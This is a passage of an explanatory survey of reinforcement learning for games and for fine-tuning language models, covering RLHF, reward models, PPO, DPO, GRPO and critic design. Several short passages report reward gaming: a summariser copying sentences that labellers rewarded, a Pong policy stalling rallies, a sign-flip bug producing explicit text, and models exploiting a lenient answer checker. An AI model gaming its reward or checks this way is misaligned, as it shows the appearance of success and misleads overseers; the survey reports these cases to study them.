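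Search contributed to this result but doesn't explain most of it. In the team's tests, search raised Ataraxos's Elo rating by about 120 points, a lead that corresponds to an expected score of about two-thirds against an opponent. In Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces a side, the policy network had already beaten three of the world's four top-ranked players without search.

### Simpler training in 2026

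OpenAI Five needed hand-designed rewards and a pool of past opponents, and AlphaStar needed human games and a league. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) tested whether a strategy game with hidden information requires any of these methods. In Generals.io, two players expand armies across a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. The paper's program used PPO, played only against the current version of itself and received a reward based only on whether it won or lost.

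It trained for seven days on four graphics processors, then played 1,147 rated games over two months on the public site and won 82.5% of them. It also beat the two highest-rated human players, 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The 32–18 result is less certain, because an equally strong player would do that well by chance about 3% of the time. The game is far simpler to simulate than StarCraft II or Dota 2, so the experiment doesn't show that the systems built for those games could have dropped their extra machinery.

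A random player almost never captures a base 17 or more steps away, so the researchers started training with the bases two to six steps apart and moved them further apart as the program improved. Adding intermediate rewards gave a lead of 150 Elo points after 24 hours but only 90 after 48 hours, which suggests that such rewards mainly save time.

According to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, researchers had long assumed that algorithms based on game theory would clearly outperform general policy-gradient methods in games with hidden information. Rudolph, Sokota and others compared the two on standard test games. According to Straka and colleagues' summary of the findings, carefully tuned policy gradients with simple regularisation did as well or better. Search is still a strong alternative. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) used new search techniques to build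 Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see the whole board.

### A learning rule found by machine

People designed the learning rules in all these systems. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh and colleagues had a program search for one instead. Each of many agents had a policy and additional outputs, most with no assigned meaning. A second network served as the learning rule. It received the agent's outputs and rewards over a stretch of play and produced targets for those outputs. The researchers adjusted this network so that agents trained by it earned more reward. They used an actor-critic method to estimate which changes would help.

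The resulting rule was developed on 57 Atari games and scored higher on them than MuZero and other leading methods. A rule could do well on those games just by fitting them, so its results on other games are more informative. It also beat existing methods, including PPO, on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used in its development.

When the researchers examined the rule, they found that its targets for current predictions depended on later predictions. The rule had come to use a form of bootstrapping for outputs whose meaning nobody had specified. This is some evidence that bootstrapping is useful in itself and isn't just a habit of human designers. The evidence is limited because the agents also had a conventional estimate of action values, and people had chosen the kind of network and data the rule could use.

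### What a match record leaves open

To find out what made TD-Gammon successful, other researchers trained a very similar backgammon network by hill climbing, which changes the weights at random and moves them towards the changed version if that version wins. This crude method produced a competent player, though a weaker one than TD-Gammon. The researchers concluded that self-play and the nature of backgammon might explain more of TD-Gammon's success than temporal-difference learning did.

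Removing one ingredient at a time, as in the DQN test, shows more directly which ones matter, but only for that particular design. Sokota and colleagues note that they did not retune the other settings when they removed parts of Ataraxos, so a different design might work well without those parts. Such tests can also miss ingredients that nobody thought to examine. In the Generals.io project, averaging the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training made it stronger by 65 Elo points on average, with almost no extra computation. Straka and colleagues note that the papers on AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and DeepNash don't discuss this technique as a way to improve the final policy.

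Match records are also weak evidence about tasks without a clear score. A win in Go is what the designers want, so training harder for it doesn't work against their goal. Even in games, developers sometimes train on a substitute for the real goal. DQN's training counted every gain in points as +1, so a 10-point target and a 100-point one earned the same reward. OpenAI Five was rewarded for gold as well as for victory, though its developers would have seen from the match results if it was collecting gold and losing.

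Games also allow unlimited practice. Tesauro noted in 1995 that a program can generate as many backgammon games as it needs, while someone training a program to trade shares may have only a fixed amount of past data. Sokota and colleagues limit their claims to problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. Nobody has such a simulator of a person who wants advice or help with a letter. Giving such help also produces no final score, so developers must construct a reward before they can train a program to do it.

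## Fine-tuning conversational models from human preferences

Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though few could write a formula for a helpful one. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) converts these preferences into a reward. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and video games, and later used it to turn language models that continue text into assistants that follow instructions.

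### From simulated robots to summaries

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a program controlling a robot or playing a game. The viewers picked the clip that better matched a short description of the task. One neural network learned to predict their choices, and its output became the reward for a second network, the policy.

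With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The program never learned to pass the first level of *Q\*bert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the driving game *Enduro* it beat a similar algorithm trained on the real score. This was because a random player seldom overtakes another car, and people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The method could also teach behaviour for which nobody had a scoring formula. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

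Christiano and colleagues trained the policies with TRPO on the robots and an actor-critic method on the games. They favoured policy gradients because the reward network kept changing during training, and such methods had already worked on similar problems. Collecting new comparisons throughout training mattered. In tests with simulated judgements, a reward network that learned only from early clips sometimes produced a *Pong* player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies were very long.

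In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used human preferences to fine-tune the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers picked the best of four continuations of a passage from a book. They preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 such choices to those of the original model 88% of the time when the goal was a positive mood, and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

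Fine-tuning was harder for summaries. After 60,000 labels, the labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. But they liked a baseline that copied the text's first three sentences even better. The model itself was mostly copying whole sentences, which the labellers rewarded but the researchers did not quite want. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. In a check of 30 Reddit summaries, 26 of the model's were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained on human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers also checked for copying because it was quick to do.

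In one training run, a bug reversed the signs of the reward and the penalty that kept the text natural. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so with the reward reversed, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep when this happened.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, put much more work into the labels. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and collected comparisons in large batches. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this feedback over the Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human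 summaries, 43% of the time.

Part of this gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. For the larger 6.7-billion-parameter model, length accounted for about a third of the lead over imitation. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the labels took thousands of hours and the researchers lacked the resources to put the same effort into better summaries to imitate.

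### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask of GPT-3. About 40 contractors supplied the human data for InstructGPT in two forms:

- They wrote model answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
- They ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and these rankings trained the reward model.

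PPO then trained the imitation model to give answers that the reward model scored highly, using a further 31,000 prompts with no human labels. In 85% of comparisons, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest GPT-3. The figure was 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Labellers even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

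GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so these figures reflect the whole pipeline. The comparison with the imitation model is a better measure of the later stages. InstructGPT won that comparison about 73% of the time, though it had also benefited from additional human data in the form of rankings. On tasks that required using only a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

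Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the tastes of particular contractors. But Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to human values in general. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but were instructed to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

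### The reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer, which outputs one number instead of a probability for every token. It reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. Training assumes that the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one answer:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

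The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between two answers' reward scores to predict which one a person will prefer, much as Elo ratings predict the results of chess games. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. The loss for each comparison is $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. This is 0.31 if the chosen answer was already a point ahead and 1.31 if it was a point behind, and the correction is almost three times as large in the second case.

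Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by giving the labellers' own answers an average score of 0. The scores reflect how many people prefer an answer but not how strongly. If 60% of labellers strongly prefer one answer and 40% slightly prefer the other, the first still scores only about 0.4 higher.

A person who reads a prompt once and ranks nine answers to it produces 36 comparisons. These comparisons overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They stopped the overfitting by processing all the comparisons from each prompt together.

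In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on 72% of the time and those of new labellers 70% of the time. The labellers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, which limits how much better any model could do. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward model on altered summaries. When the alteration swapped people's roles, the model scored the original higher 97% of the time, so it was sensitive to more than style. But when a human editor improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. Training a policy on those scores gives it an incentive to write longer summaries than people want.

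### PPO, the KL penalty and the critic

The policy doesn't train on the reward model's score alone. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty keeps some variety in the answers. It also keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, which matters because a policy that optimises the score too hard eventually produces answers that score well but that people dislike.

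The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the penalty splits into a small charge at each token. The critic, also called a *value head* when it is an extra output layer on a language model, predicts the final score minus the charges still to come. With no discounting, the TD error at token $a_t$ is

$$\delta_t = r_t - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

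where $r_t$ is the reward model's score at the last token and zero before it, and the value after the last token is zero.

Suppose the critic predicts 0.4 for a half-written answer and 0.7 after the model adds the next token. If the policy gives that token twice the probability the reference model does, and $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty is $0.05 \times \log 2$, or about 0.035. The TD error is $0.7 - 0.4 - 0.035 = 0.265$, so PPO makes the token more likely.

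Stiennon and colleagues combined the TD errors using generalized advantage estimation with $\lambda = 0.95$. In a 48-token summary, the last TD error, which contains the actual score, has a weight of only about 9% in the first token's advantage ($0.95^{47} \approx 0.09$). Updates for the early tokens therefore depend mostly on the critic's predictions. Both OpenAI teams started the critic as a copy of the reward model, which had learned to score finished answers, so the critic still had to learn to estimate the value of unfinished ones. Stiennon and colleagues also kept the critic and the policy in separate networks, because the critic's early updates could otherwise damage the policy.

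Training on the reward made InstructGPT worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the damage by mixing in updates that made text from GPT-3's original training data more likely. These updates had little effect on labellers' preferences.

### The optimum of the penalised objective

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, write $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and define the policy

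$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels the reference probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

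If two possible answers have reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards of 0 and 1, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the first keeps its weight of 0.8 and the second gets $0.2 \times e^2 \approx 1.48$. Dividing by the total of 2.28 gives probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65. Other values of $\beta$ give quite different policies.

| $\beta$ | First answer (reward 0) | Second answer (reward 1) |
|---|---|---|
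| 5 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the second answer, but the penalty leaves the first some probability. Two answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. An answer the reference model could never produce still has zero probability.

InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$, which makes the penalty weak. If one answer is a million times less likely than another under the reference model, it needs a reward only $0.02 \times \log(10^6) \approx 0.28$ higher to become equally likely at the optimum. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference means just 57% of people prefer it. A slim majority preference could therefore override, at the optimum, almost anything the model had learned about which answers are normal.

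In practice, training stops well short of this optimum. PPO can't reinforce an answer that it never samples, and InstructGPT trained on only 256,000 answers, or about eight per prompt. Ziegler and colleagues measured the shortfall on a task with a known reward. They estimated the optimum by reweighting many samples from the reference model. After two million continuations, PPO was still clearly below it, although longer training closed most of the gap. Both $\beta$ and the amount of training therefore limit how far a policy moves.

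### Returning to REINFORCE

PPO is computationally demanding for large language models. Lambert's chapter *Reinforcement Learning* lists four models in the PPO pipeline: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic, which also needs training.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) argued that much of PPO's machinery solves a problem that language models don't have. PPO's safeguards come from tasks in which the policy starts out almost random and its gradient estimates are very noisy. A fine-tuned language model already writes sensible text and puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. When the researchers varied $\lambda$, reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, which removes the critic's intermediate predictions from the advantage estimate. PPO's clip seldom took effect, and removing it did no harm.

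They also questioned whether each token needs to be a separate action. The reward model scores only complete answers, so they treated a whole answer as one action and used REINFORCE. Their preferred version, *REINFORCE leave-one-out* or RLOO, samples several answers to a prompt and gives each one a baseline equal to the average score of the others. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The baseline for the first is about 0.37, so its advantage is 0.53. The advantages of the rest are 0, −0.13 and −0.40. An answer's own score never enters its baseline, as Williams's theorem requires, so the average update stays correct.

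RLOO reached higher rewards than PPO on summarisation and dialogue with models of around seven billion parameters, and another language model used as a judge chose RLOO's answers more often. The result may not hold for much longer answers, where giving every token equal credit works less well.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the sampling as well. Their method, *direct preference optimization* or DPO, reverses the formula for the optimum. If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must be

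$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But $Z$ is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. The loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big)$$

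In the two-answer example, the optimal policy changed the answers' probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to about 0.35 and 0.65. The term $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is −0.41 for the first answer and +0.59 for the second. These values differ by exactly 1, which is the gap between the two answers' rewards.

Training therefore looks like supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs, with no separate reward model, critic or sampling. It reaches the same policy as the full pipeline if there are unlimited comparisons covering every possible answer and the model can represent the optimal policy.

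Datasets usually contain only a few answers to each prompt, and the DPO loss constrains only the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the preferred answer starts at a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one at 0.1, and training lowers them to 0.1 and 0.01. The loss improves because the ratio grows from 2 to 10. But the preferred answer is now half as likely, and the total probability of all other answers has risen from 0.7 to 0.89, although no one has compared any of them. PPO or RLOO would sample from those other answers and the reward model would score them, though its scores may be inaccurate on unfamiliar text. DPO provides no such feedback unless developers collect new pairs from the updated model and train on them.

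Experiments have given mixed results on how much this matters. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on summarisation and short dialogues. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tuned PPO more carefully and found that it outperformed DPO on dialogue and programming tasks.

### Training language models with Bellman equations

All these methods either omit temporal-difference learning or use it only in the critic. A few researchers have used it to train language models more directly. Among them were Jaques and colleagues, who used a modified form of Q-learning to train models of music and dialogue. Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty from their work.

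Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) introduced *implicit language Q-learning*, or ILQL, which learns from a fixed set of recorded text. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over every possible next token, including thousands that never follow that text in the data, so their estimated values are little more than guesses. ILQL instead fits each state's value to the better outcomes in the data by penalising underestimates more heavily than overestimates. If two recorded continuations have values of 0.8 and 0.2, equal penalties give the average, 0.5, but a 9-to-1 ratio gives 0.74. To generate text, ILQL multiplies each token's probability under an ordinary language model by an exponential of the token's estimated advantage. This is the KL-penalised optimum again, applied one token at a time. The tests included the word game Wordle and a task of asking questions to identify an image.

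ArCHer (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) used temporal differences only between turns of a conversation, and a policy gradient for the tokens within each turn. A ten-turn task therefore needs a chain of ten predictions instead of thousands. The critic that makes these predictions can also learn from old conversations, which helps when new ones are slow or costly to produce.

Work from 2025 made use of a link between the Bellman equation and the penalised optimum. When the policy is optimal and the values are exact, the TD error defined above, including the penalty, is zero at every token. Adding up the errors over a whole answer cancels the intermediate values and leaves

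$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - V(x) = 0$$

where $V(x)$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$. DPO removes the unknown $V(x)$ by subtracting one answer's equation from another's. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates it from the language model's own outputs and trains the model to make the square of the left-hand side small. The method needs no separate critic and only one answer per prompt. Its developers reported better results than PPO on mathematical problems. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) derived losses for individual tokens from the same equations, and can learn from old or borrowed answers.

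Q-learning methods remain much less common than policy gradients for fine-tuning language models, and no single experiment explains why. One likely reason is that a pretrained language model is already a good policy but not a good value function. A policy gradient can improve it from the first update, while Q-learning must first learn the value of tens of thousands of possible tokens in each state. The known weaknesses of bootstrapping also apply, since Q-learning takes the maximum over many noisy estimates and a long answer requires a long chain of predictions. The main advantage of off-policy learning, the reuse of old data, matters less when a developer can easily generate and score new answers. That advantage should grow for agents whose attempts take hours or involve real people.

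### Pipelines in 2025 and 2026

Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, centre their analysis of current training on PPO, GRPO and preference methods such as DPO. They report that recent reasoning systems often omit the critic, largely to save memory, and use GRPO, which compares each answer with the average of several answers to the same prompt. PPO with a critic is also still used.

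The source of the reward has changed as much as the algorithm. Rewards now come from programs that check answers and language models that judge them, as well as from human comparisons. An AI judge can supply the comparisons for training a reward model or score the policy's answers directly.

Developers often combine several of these methods in one model. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 (2025) with supervised learning on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1 (2025) used GRPO in its last stage, with rewards from automatic checks for mathematics and code, and from reward models trained on preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. Learned preferences therefore still shape how such models converse, even where most of the reinforcement learning targets problems with checkable answers.

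## Training on checkable answers, and whether a critic helps

A computer can mark a mathematical answer without a person or a reward model. Marking takes so little compute that developers can have a language model attempt the same problem many times, and many now use the average score of those attempts in place of PPO's critic. Whether this is better than using a critic seems to depend largely on how many attempts go into each update and how long each attempt is.

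### Rewards from automatic checks

In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. For programming problems, a checker runs tests on the model's code. For an agent that types commands into a terminal, the checker can run hidden tests on the files the agent leaves behind. Researchers call training on such rewards *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*.

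A checker's rules can still differ from what its designers want. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematical problems whose answers were supposed to go in a marked box. One version of the checker also accepted the last number in an unboxed answer, and models trained with it gradually stopped using the box. A stricter checker prevented this without lowering accuracy. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) left one task out of a benchmark for terminal agents because its input data were missing and an empty report would have earned full marks.

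### Group relative policy optimization

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematical language model with seven billion parameters. For each problem, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and a checker or reward model scores them. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. A solution that sets up the problem correctly and slips in the last line is therefore penalised from its first token.

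The rest of GRPO is almost the same as PPO. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratios, clip and KL penalty, but makes the penalty a separate term in the objective instead of subtracting it from each token's reward.

The average of 0.25 is an estimate of a value, the expected score before the model has written anything. PPO's critic predicts this value from experience with other problems, whereas GRPO measures it again for every prompt. GRPO does not estimate the value of partly written answers.

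Unlike RLOO's baseline, GRPO's includes the answer's own score, but this makes little difference. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO gives the correct answer an advantage of 1 and the others −1/3. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation gives 0.75 and −0.25, three-quarters as much. Wei and colleagues show that, for any group of $G$ answers, including the answer's own score multiplies the average update by $1 - 1/G$ and leaves its direction unchanged.

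If all the attempts in a group succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. With 16 attempts per group, this happens in about 19% of groups when the model solves the problem 90% of the time, and in about 85% when it solves the problem 99% or 1% of the time. As a model improves, more of its practice therefore goes to problems it no longer learns from.

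### DeepSeek-R1 and the corrections to GRPO

GRPO became widely known through DeepSeek's R1 models, which Guo, Yang and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They trained one of the models, R1-Zero, from a base language model without worked examples of reasoning, using GRPO with rewards only for correct answers and for following a required format. During training, its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer. Large gains therefore don't require a critic, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish whether a critic would have produced them sooner, or whether the training added abilities or made existing ones more reliable.

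Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out two biases in the original GRPO formula. One arises because GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, so the longer a wrong answer is, the weaker the correction to each token. With an advantage of −0.58, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens contributes −0.00058 per token, while one of 10,000 tokens contributes a tenth of that.

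The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of 16 answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 if eight are correct but about 0.24 if only one is. The division therefore roughly doubles the weight of very hard and very easy problems relative to evenly split ones. Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. For right-or-wrong rewards, removing this one has a modest effect, because in groups of up to 16 it changes the relative weights by at most about a factor of two. With continuous rewards there is no such limit. On one simulated pendulum task, Wei and colleagues found that the groups' standard deviations came to differ by a factor of more than 600, and GRPO did worse with the division than without it.

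DAPO, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues also published in 2025, made several changes. *CATPO* (2026) mentions two of them: averaging the loss over tokens instead of answers, and *dynamic sampling*, which discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples more. DAPO also dropped the KL penalty and raised the upper limit of PPO's clip. *AgentMath* (2025) adopted the higher limit to encourage exploration and to help the model learn from rare tokens. With the usual limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 1% stops contributing to the gradient once it reaches 1.2%, while a token at 50% can reach 60%. A higher limit lets the probability of unlikely tokens rise further when they lead to good answers.

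Dynamic sampling makes each update more informative, but the model must also generate answers that the method then discards. When Singh and colleagues counted the tokens in those answers, dynamic sampling ended 1.8 percentage points behind ordinary GRPO on two small models.

### The arguments for and against a critic

According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely stopped using critics after R1, citing memory use, simplicity and the poor quality of the critics' estimates. A critic is often as large as the policy, and training it means storing its gradients and the optimizer's running averages as well as its weights. It also has its own learning rate and may need a warm-up period before the policy can safely use it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO avoids this extra copy of the model but often runs with far more samples per prompt.

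The complaint about quality is more serious, because a critic that can't tell a good step from a bad one wastes the memory it uses. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, measured the true value of each partial answer by having a model finish it at least 128 times and counting the successes. The success rate often jumped or fell sharply within an answer, but the critic's predictions stayed almost flat and sometimes moved the wrong way. The critic could still distinguish answers likely to succeed from those likely to fail, but it had lost the information about individual steps that PPO is supposed to have and GRPO lacks.

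In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical reason why training might work without a critic. A transformer's attention connects later tokens to earlier ones, so computing the gradient already passes information backwards through the answer. They argue that this signal approximates the gradient of the value function, most closely when the model is nearly certain of each token. Their argument starts from a version of text generation in which every step is differentiable. In an actual model, gradients cannot pass through the choice of a token, and the update still multiplies every token's gradient by the same advantage.

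A critic could, however, assign credit to individual steps, so that training can discourage a bad step even in an attempt that succeeds. Training with a critic can also use a single attempt at each problem, while GRPO needs several. This difference is small when an attempt takes seconds, but considerable when an agent spends an hour running software. Repeated attempts may be impossible if an attempt changes something that nobody can reset.

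David Silver and Richard Sutton made a broader version of this case in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect future systems to learn mainly from long streams of their own interaction with the world, and they think that training on human judgements has drawn attention away from value functions. A system pursuing a goal over months would need to estimate how well things are going before the final outcome, whereas GRPO can only compare attempts after they end. Silver and Sutton are arguing for a direction for the field, and they don't test an algorithm in the essay.

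### Repairing the critic

Long answers cause trouble for PPO with generalized advantage estimation. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the actual score's weight in the first token's advantage estimate falls from about 9% in a 48-token summary to less than $10^{-22}$ in a 1,000-token solution, so updates to early tokens in long answers depend almost entirely on the critic. If the critic's targets use the same $\lambda$, it also learns its early predictions mostly from its later ones, and errors can persist.

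Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, attributed PPO's failures on long reasoning to such problems and to badly initialised critics. They trained the critic on its own before reinforcement learning began. They also gave the critic a $\lambda$ of 1, so that it learned from actual outcomes, and kept a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. VAPO, by an overlapping team, added a $\lambda$ that depends on the answer's length $L$:

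$$\lambda(L) = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The actual outcome then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token, however long the answer is. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weight is roughly 0.14 whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or 10,000. VAPO scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME with a 32-billion-parameter model, more than 10 points above DAPO's reported result. VAPO combined many changes, so the score doesn't isolate the critic's contribution.

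Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, changed one thing at a time. They trained a small model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, reasoning that any sound method should reach a reward of nearly 100%. Standard PPO improved and then collapsed. Their final recipe, BPCO, came from the following fixes.

- They limited the change in each token's absolute probability instead of its ratio. A limit of 0.1, for example, would let a token at 1% rise to 11% and one at 50% rise to 60%. This stabilised training with $\lambda = 1$, but it became unstable again at 0.99.
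- They forced the critic's predictions to lie between 0 and 1. The usual output layer had produced values outside this range, which can't be right when the reward is always 0 or 1.
- They trained the critic on final rewards. With bootstrapped targets, the critic had appeared to explain nearly all the variation in its target while the policy's training remained unstable, because the target contained its own earlier predictions.
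- They stopped rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. When a policy is nearly perfect, its advantages should be close to zero, and rescaling turns the remaining noise into large updates.

BPCO also uses VAPO's length-dependent $\lambda$. On about 40,000 problems, it beat both Dr. GRPO and a critic-based method that lacked the second and fourth repairs. It beat Dr. GRPO on one model of 30 billion parameters and roughly matched it on another of the same size. BPCO sampled one answer per problem and Dr. GRPO sampled 16, but the total number of answers was the same. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison leaves out the critic's memory and computing time.

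A critic is discarded after training, so it can use information the policy never receives. Giving the critic the reference answer helped on the large dataset, but the policy overfitted sooner on the small one.

Li and colleagues proposed an explanation for the flat predictions. When the critic learns from final rewards, every token in an answer has the same target $R$. The critic's average squared error over the answer then splits into two parts:

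$$\text{average loss} = (\bar{v} - R)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(v)$$

Here $\bar{v}$ is the average of the critic's predictions within the answer and $\mathrm{Var}(v)$ is their variance, so the second term penalises variation in the predictions. If the critic predicts 0.2 for the first half of an answer and 0.8 for the second, its loss is 0.34 whether the answer is right or wrong, whereas a constant prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Averaged over enough answers, the true values still have the lowest loss, so this penalty can distort the predictions only while data or training are limited. Neighbouring tokens also produce nearly identical updates, which makes the predictions more alike.

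Their remedy is to train the critic at only three or four widely spaced points in each answer. Average accuracy on seven mathematical tests was as follows.

| Model | PPO | GRPO | PPO with a sparsely trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |

The gain is large for the smaller model, but the reason for it is less certain. Using three randomly chosen points also limits the penalty to three predictions, yet this gave only 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. The spacing of the points and whether they cover the end of the answer therefore seem to matter more than the number of points.

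### When a poor critic adds noise

A baseline is supposed to reduce noise, but a bad one increases it. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, measured a critic's usefulness by its *explained variance*:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - \hat{V})}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

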